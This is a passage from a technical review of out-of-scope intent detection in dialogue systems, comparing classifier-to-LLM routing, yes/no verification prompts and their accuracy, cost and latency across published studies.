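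On Powerplay11, the hybrid with 20 passes scored 0.690, higher than SetFit (0.639) or Claude 3 Haiku (0.646) alone. On OADP, it scored 0.485, lower than Claude 3 Haiku's 0.619. SetFit was trained on shoppers' queries to an assistant, and the forum questions in OADP use different language. Its repeated predictions probably agreed with one another on many requests that it got wrong, so the hybrid didn't send them to the language model.

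### Routing to a fine-tuned model

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, by Zaera, Popa and colleagues, describes a router that measures uncertainty differently and uses a specially trained second model. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, first ranks the known intents. A clustering method then approximates the request's vector as a weighted mix of nearby reference vectors, which it learned from the training requests. The approximation error is the uncertainty score. If it exceeds a threshold, Llama 3.1 8B receives the request with descriptions of DistilBERT's three most probable intents and chooses one of them or "out of scope".

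Fine-tuning taught Llama when to choose "out of scope", although the designers had no OOD requests. They took about five training requests per intent and used each one twice:

- In one copy, the candidates are DistilBERT's top three intents and the right answer is the request's true intent.
- In the other, the candidates are three random intents that exclude the true one, and the right answer is "out of scope".

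The second kind of example is easier than the real task. Three random intents usually have little to do with the request, while DistilBERT's top three for a near-OOD request are the closest matches on the list. Removing the true intent from DistilBERT's ranking would make harder examples, but the paper does not test this.

The table gives F1 on HINT3, averaged over its three datasets, and on 6,492 real requests to the company's system, which has 42 intents.

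| Llama 3.1 8B | Requests routed | HINT3 | In-house data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Few | 0.607 | 0.831 |
| Not fine-tuned | All | 0.623 | 0.748 |
| Fine-tuned | Few | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| Fine-tuned | Many | 0.761 | 0.853 |
| Fine-tuned | All | 0.757 | 0.850 |

Zaera and colleagues' best HINT3 score, 0.761, is slightly above those of Claude 3 Haiku (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.738) in Arora and colleagues' tests, and above the 0.752 of Arora and colleagues' two-step method. These gaps of one or two points are small, given that 0.761 is the best result from three thresholds, but it is still a good score for an 8-billion-parameter model.

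Fine-tuning mattered more than the amount of routing. With every in-house request going to Llama, fine-tuning raised OOD recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and accuracy on known intents from 76.8% to 85.6%. OOD precision stayed at about 51%, so about half of the flags were still false alarms. Since recall rose while precision stayed the same, the false rejection rate must have risen by about three quarters. But the separation between known and unseen requests also grew by roughly half a standard deviation, so a change of threshold does not explain the improvement.

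Accuracy on known intents fell on all three HINT3 datasets, by less than one point on Curekart and by five to six points on the other two. Whether the router beats the two-step method also depends on the share of requests that are OOD. On Powerplay11, the two-step method caught 95.0% of OOD requests and the router caught 74.8%, but the router labelled 55.7% of known requests correctly, compared with 41.1% for the two-step method. At these rates, if every error counts equally, the router makes fewer errors when less than about 42% of requests are OOD.

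A model fine-tuned on Curekart's intent definitions did about as well on the other two HINT3 datasets as models fine-tuned on those datasets' own definitions. A company may therefore be able to reuse one fine-tuned model for several assistants, although each assistant still needs its own classifier.

### What a router misses

DistilBERT can only output known intents, so an OOD request that stays with it always becomes a false acceptance. The router catches the request only if the doubt score is high and Llama then chooses "out of scope":

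OOD recall = share of OOD requests routed × recall on the routed ones

Zaera and colleagues' router sent 70% of Curekart's OOD requests to the language model at the strictest threshold and 96% at the loosest. The corresponding ranges were 84–98% for SOFMattress and 79–98% for Powerplay11. On Curekart, the strictest threshold therefore limits OOD recall to 70%, however good the language model is. At the loosest threshold, the router missed only about 4% of Curekart's OOD requests and Llama caught about 78% of those it received, so most of the remaining errors were Llama's.

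Near-OOD requests are the most likely to go undetected, because a classifier is often as confident on them as on known requests. More training data can raise that confidence further, as it did for RoBERTa on banking requests, and a router would then send fewer near-OOD requests to the language model.

Rafe and Das give a formula for when routing pays off:

accuracy of the pair = A + e × D

The pair's accuracy is A + eD, where A is the classifier's accuracy alone, e is the share of requests it passes to the language model, and D is how much more accurate the language model is on those requests. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate and passes on 30% of requests, of which it would get 60% right and the language model 80%. The pair's accuracy is then 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 91%. The pair beats the language model alone only if the classifier is more accurate than the language model on the requests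 it keeps.

In Zaera and colleagues' in-house results, a weaker second model, Llama without fine-tuning, lowered the system's F1 from 0.831 to 0.748 as it took over more requests.

Studies of decision models report similar limits. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early work on them, found that passing requests to a stronger model recovers little when both models make the same errors. *JevCascade* (2026), which covers 16 datasets, found that the effect of the first model's badly calibrated confidence ranged from a nine-point loss to a three-point gain. A router needs accurate confidence estimates from the classifier, and these are hardest to produce for requests unlike anything in its training data.

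### Checking one proposed intent

Verification avoids that dependence because the language model sees every request. Sali and Toraman took the intent their simple classifier ranked first, ignored its confidence, and asked GPT-4o whether the request belonged to that intent. GPT-4o could answer only "yes" or "no", and "no" meant OOD. They wrote three versions of the question:

- The balanced prompt gives up to 45 example requests for the proposed intent and asks for a neutral comparison.
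- The sceptical prompt uses the same examples but tells the model to look for subtle differences.
- The contrastive prompt adds examples from the classifier's second and third choices, labelled as out of scope.

The table compares them with the ordinary prompt that lists every intent with ten examples of each. Half of the intents are hidden. Each cell gives OOD recall, then known-intent F1, as percentages.

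| Dataset | Full list | Balanced | Sceptical | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 54.9, 90.6 | 62.7, 93.0 | 84.0, 89.7 | 70.7, 93.3 |
| CLINC150 | 87.1, 94.8 | 96.8, 95.8 | 99.4, 90.5 | 96.4, 95.5 |
| DSTC Finance | 92.7, 91.3 | 95.9, 92.1 | 98.4, 88.4 | 94.1, 91.9 |
| In-house banking | 84.3, 90.0 | 84.6, 87.3 | 94.0, 81.4 | 89.6, 87.7 |
| In-house insurance | 70.7, 91.1 | 79.8, 86.4 | 85.6, 82.3 | 90.2, 85.7 |
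| In-house telecommunications | 78.6, 78.0 | 83.4, 83.1 | 93.0, 75.6 | 88.5, 82.3 |

On BANKING77, the sceptical prompt caught 84.0% of OOD requests, compared with 66.0% for GPT-4o with no examples and 54.9% with ten examples per intent. Its F1 on known intents was within a point of the ten-example prompt's. With half the intents hidden, the published scores imply that the sceptical prompt wrongly flagged about 12% of known requests and the ten-example prompt about 5%.

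The three prompts differ mainly in how readily they reject. On BANKING77, their separation was between 2.0 and 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for the full-list prompt. Verification also improved separation on CLINC150, from 2.8 to about 3.5, and on the telecommunications data, from 1.8 to about 2.4. Separation stayed about the same on the other three datasets, so the higher recall there came mostly from a looser threshold for flagging. A designer who wants only a looser threshold could reword the full-list prompt instead.

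Weaker language models gained the most. The next table shows OOD recall in separate runs with three models.

| Dataset | Model | Full list, no examples | Balanced check | Contrastive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | GPT-4o | 81.3% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| CLINC150 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.8% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| CLINC150 | Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| In-house insurance | GPT-4o | 79.5% | 79.8% | 90.2% |
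| In-house insurance | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.9% | 78.9% | 85.4% |
| In-house insurance | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.6% | 72.5% | 82.3% |

Llama 3.1 reached 95.1% on CLINC150 with the balanced check, while its implied false rejection rate fell from about 11% with the full list to about 4%, so it was not just rejecting more of everything. The gain came partly from the classifier, which chose the intent, and partly from the examples, which the zero-shot prompt lacked. Examples alone do not explain it, because ten examples per intent in a full list had raised Llama's recall only to 56.8%.

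### Why one yes-or-no question is easier

Given a full list of intents, the model has to both find the closest one and judge whether it is close enough. In verification, the classifier has already found the closest intent, so the model only compares the request with that one, and the prompt contains little else to distract it.

Pairing the two also leaves fewer chances for error, because the language model can wrongly accept only the intent the classifier proposes. The gain is smaller than this suggests, because the classifier proposes the closest match it can find, which is also the intent the language model is most likely to accept wrongly.

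The form of the answer may matter more than the length of the list. "No" is an ordinary answer to a yes-or-no question, while "none of these" competes with options that each look partly right. Jev's results on short sums fit this explanation. Shortening the list helped GPT-4o much less than the sceptical check did. With ten examples per intent in the prompt, the shorter list raised OOD recall on BANKING77 by under four points.

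Sali and Toraman changed the wording, the number of examples and the form of the question together, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o would pick an intent from the full list, with no fallback option, and then check its choice with the same three prompts. This would also show whether the classifier is needed.

When the language model only verifies the classifier's proposed intent, it can reject a wrong one but cannot supply the right one. If it does reject the proposal, the system flags a request it supports. Known-intent accuracy therefore cannot exceed the classifier's. On the in-house data, where the classifier had about ten examples per intent for banking and about five for insurance, all three checks had lower known-intent F1 than GPT-4o with the full list of intents.

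The problem probably gets worse as the list of intents grows. When the insurance list grew from 17 intents to 51, the contrastive check's OOD recall rose from 90.2% to 93.4%, while the full-list prompt's fell by 24 points. But the contrastive check's F1 for telling unseen intents from known ones fell from 89.4% to 79.6%, below the full-list prompt's 81.3%. The contrastive check must have rejected many more known requests, perhaps because the classifier proposed the wrong intent more often.

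### Conversations with several people

Castillo-López and colleagues tested routing on conversations among three or more people, where an utterance may depend on what someone else has just said. They trained five copies of BERT from different random starting points, with ten examples per intent, and gave each copy the previous three utterances as context. If the copies' probabilities varied too much, the utterance went to a language model. That model received the full list of intents in one version and only a shortlist based on BERT's probabilities in the other. The table shows their results with DeepSeek-R1 70B as the language model.

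| System | Hospital robot: known-intent accuracy | Hospital robot: OOD F1 | Television dialogues: known-intent accuracy | Television dialogues: OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 50.4% | 40.7% | 10.5% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek alone | 89.5% | 35.9% | 41.2% | 35.1% |
| Routing, full list | 91.0% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 28.5% |
| Routing, shortlist | 91.7% | 45.0% | 41.7% | 29.5% |

"BERT alone" flags every request on which the copies disagree. Its OOD F1 of 49.4% on the television dialogues is the highest result, but flagging every utterance would score about 55%, because about 38% of utterances in that dataset are OOD.

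With the full list, routing had a lower OOD F1 than DeepSeek alone on both datasets. This is expected because DeepSeek flags the same requests if its prompt does not change, but routing sends it only some of them. Routing with a full list can therefore reduce false rejections but cannot raise OOD recall above DeepSeek's own.

In the published scores for the hospital robot, BERT was uncertain about 86 of the 160 test requests, including 23 of the 27 OOD ones. DeepSeek then flagged at most nine of those 23, so it missed at least 14, while BERT, the router, missed four. The language model was the weaker component here, whereas Arora and colleagues found that the router was weaker on forum questions.

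### Cost and latency

The saving from routing depends on how many requests reach the language model. Arora and colleagues and Castillo-López and colleagues do not need to state this share for a reader to estimate it, because the hybrid's latency is roughly the classifier's plus that share of the language model's:

share routed ≈ (hybrid latency − classifier latency) / language model latency

| Hybrid system | Classifier passes | Language model alone | Hybrid | Share routed (calculated) |
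|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit and Claude 3 Haiku | 10 passes, 0.30 s | 2.35 s | 1.01 s | 30% |
| SetFit and Mistral Large | 10 passes, 0.30 s | 3.87 s | 1.45 s | 30% |
| BERT and Mixtral 8x7B | 5 passes, 0.07 s | 1.93 s | 1.10 s | 54% |
| BERT and Llama 3 70B | 5 passes, 0.07 s | 4.04 s | 2.24 s | 54% |

The 54% matches the 86 uncertain requests out of 160. Both studies used tests with many OOD requests, so a live assistant that receives few of them would probably route a smaller share to the language model. Arora and colleagues ran the dropout passes one after another, and running them in parallel would cut most of the classifier's 0.3 seconds.

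Wait times in a hybrid would also vary widely, which an average does not show. In Rodrigues and Vas' tests, RoBERTa answered in 2.4 milliseconds on their own hardware at no extra charge. Claude Haiku 4.5 took a median of 981 milliseconds, and over 1,787 milliseconds for the slowest 5% of requests, and cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests. If a router sent 30% of requests to Claude, the cost would fall to about $0.075 per 1,000. Most users would get an immediate answer, but the others would wait about a second, twice the half-second limit Rodrigues and Vas use for conversation. They recommend a hybrid that also routes speech when background noise makes the transcript unreliable, but they did not build one.

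Verification calls the language model for every request, so every request has to wait for it. It saves money by using shorter prompts. On CLINC150 with half the intents known, the full-list prompt held 750 example requests, while the balanced check held at most 45. Sali and Toraman did not measure cost or latency. They suggest skipping the check when the classifier is very confident, which would save calls but, as with the router, miss unseen intents that the classifier confidently mislabels.

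The second model can be another small classifier instead of a language model. The smartwatch requests that Schneider and colleagues labelled had all fallen below the deployed classifier's confidence threshold, so they are the kind of requests that would be passed to a second model. The researchers trained new small classifiers on these requests and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and with language models of about 4 billion parameters. After the accidental recordings were set aside, each system chose among 18 functions, "unclear" and "unavailable".

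| System | Macro-F1, full list | Macro-F1, five candidates | Latency, full list | Latency, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on BGE-M3 vectors | 0.810 | – | about 40 ms | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.727 | 0.675 | 270 ms | 526 ms |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.721 | 0.674 | 643 ms | 532 ms |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.679 | 0.707 | 216 ms | 877 ms |

Limiting the three language models to five candidate functions from another classifier lowered macro-F1 for two of them. The right function may often have been missing from the five, since the deployed system had already failed to recognise these requests, but Schneider and colleagues did not measure this. The small classifier had the advantage of training on labelled fallbacks, which a new assistant lacks, and larger language models might have done better. But a company that has labelled a few thousand flagged requests can train a second classifier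 on them, and the one in this study ran on a laptop.
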